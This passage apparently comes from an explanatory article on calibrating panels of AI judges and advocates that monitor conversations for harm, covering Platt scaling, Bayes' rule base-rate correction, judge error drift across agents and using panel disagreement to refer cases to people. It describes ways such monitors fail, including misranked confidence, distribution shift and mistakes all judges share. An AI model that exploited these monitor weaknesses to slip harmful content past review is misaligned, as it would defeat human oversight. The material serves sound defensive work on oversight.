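*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that Platt scaling consistently reduced calibration error in the final round of debates. But Platt scaling cannot fix confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were right only 58% of the time. Platt scaling could lower both confidence levels, but it would still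 rank the less accurate answers higher.

The adjustment also needs labelled cases. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that models built to detect harmful content were miscalibrated, and noted that operators may not have suitable labelled cases.

### When harm is rarer than in the test set

An operator who collects harmful cases for a test may end up with a set in which half the conversations are harmful. Scores adjusted on that set will be far too high in ordinary use, where perhaps 1% are. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that Bayes' rule can correct this without a new model. If π₁ is the base rate in the test set and π₂ the one in use, then

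new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% divides the odds by 99, which leaves a probability of about 3.9%. So of 100 conversations scored 0.8 in ordinary use, about four would be harmful, not 80. The correction divides the odds of every case by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

Whether a 3.9% chance of harm justifies an alarm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 1%, so the alarm is justified. If a miss is as bad as ten, the threshold is about 9%, so it isn't. An operator who took the score of 0.8 at face value would raise the alarm in both cases.

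The correction assumes that only the mix of cases has changed. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) applies it to predictions of antibiotic resistance at different hospitals, and states that resistant infections must look the same at every hospital, as must non-resistant ones. A harm monitor would violate this assumption if its test set contained blatant requests for poison and real users sent subtle ones.

Correcting for a judge's errors can fail even when the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured judges' error rates on one AI agent's work and used them to correct comparisons involving another agent. The average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points because the judges made different mistakes with different agents. Adding an advocate or rewriting its instructions also changes what the deciding judge reads, so the operator should then label new cases and refit the correction.

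### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

Some cases stay uncertain even when the scores are well calibrated, and disagreement on the panel may help find them. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) has five models from different companies judge each response, and people review every three-to-two split. These splits occurred in 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the question.

Disagreement between assigned advocates is less informative. If one must always argue for an alarm and the other always against it, sending every disagreement to a person would mean sending every case. A useful signal has to vary with the case, and could be the gap between the advocates' risk scores, a concession by one of them, or a deciding judge's score close to the threshold. In the pesticide case, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would suggest a need for human review only if the advocates' scores were usually closer together.

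*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested a subtler signal, the similarity of the panel members' written reasons. The researchers gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different perspectives, including one focused on harm and one on free expression, and asked each whether to remove a post. Each copy could reach either verdict. The researchers then used software to measure how similar the copies' reasons were.

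Of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection, 762 produced a three-to-two split, far too many to send to people. In 127 of these, the copies gave similar reasons but reached opposite verdicts. Human annotators also disagreed most about these 127 posts. One post accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying everything "we" had built. The copies cited the same hostile language and political context but weighed them differently.

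The votes and the similarity of the reasons together predicted, with an AUROC of 0.72, which posts people would disagree about. The votes alone reached 0.66, and a single copy's stated confidence reached 0.61. Removing either the free-expression or the harm-focused perspective made the predictions worse, and using five copies with identical instructions made them worse still. Assigned perspectives can therefore help find contested cases, even if they don't make the verdicts more accurate.

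But human disagreement is different from panel error. People may disagree about a post because they hold different values, context is missing or some were careless. An operator who wants to catch mistakes should use labelled cases to check whether the panel is wrong more often when the signal is strong.

The referral rule also determines how much harm a mistaken plea for restraint can do. If a strong plea sends a possible poisoning to a human reviewer instead of canceling the alarm, the reviewer can still act on it. However, disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges share, so people should also read a random sample of the cases on which the panel agreed.
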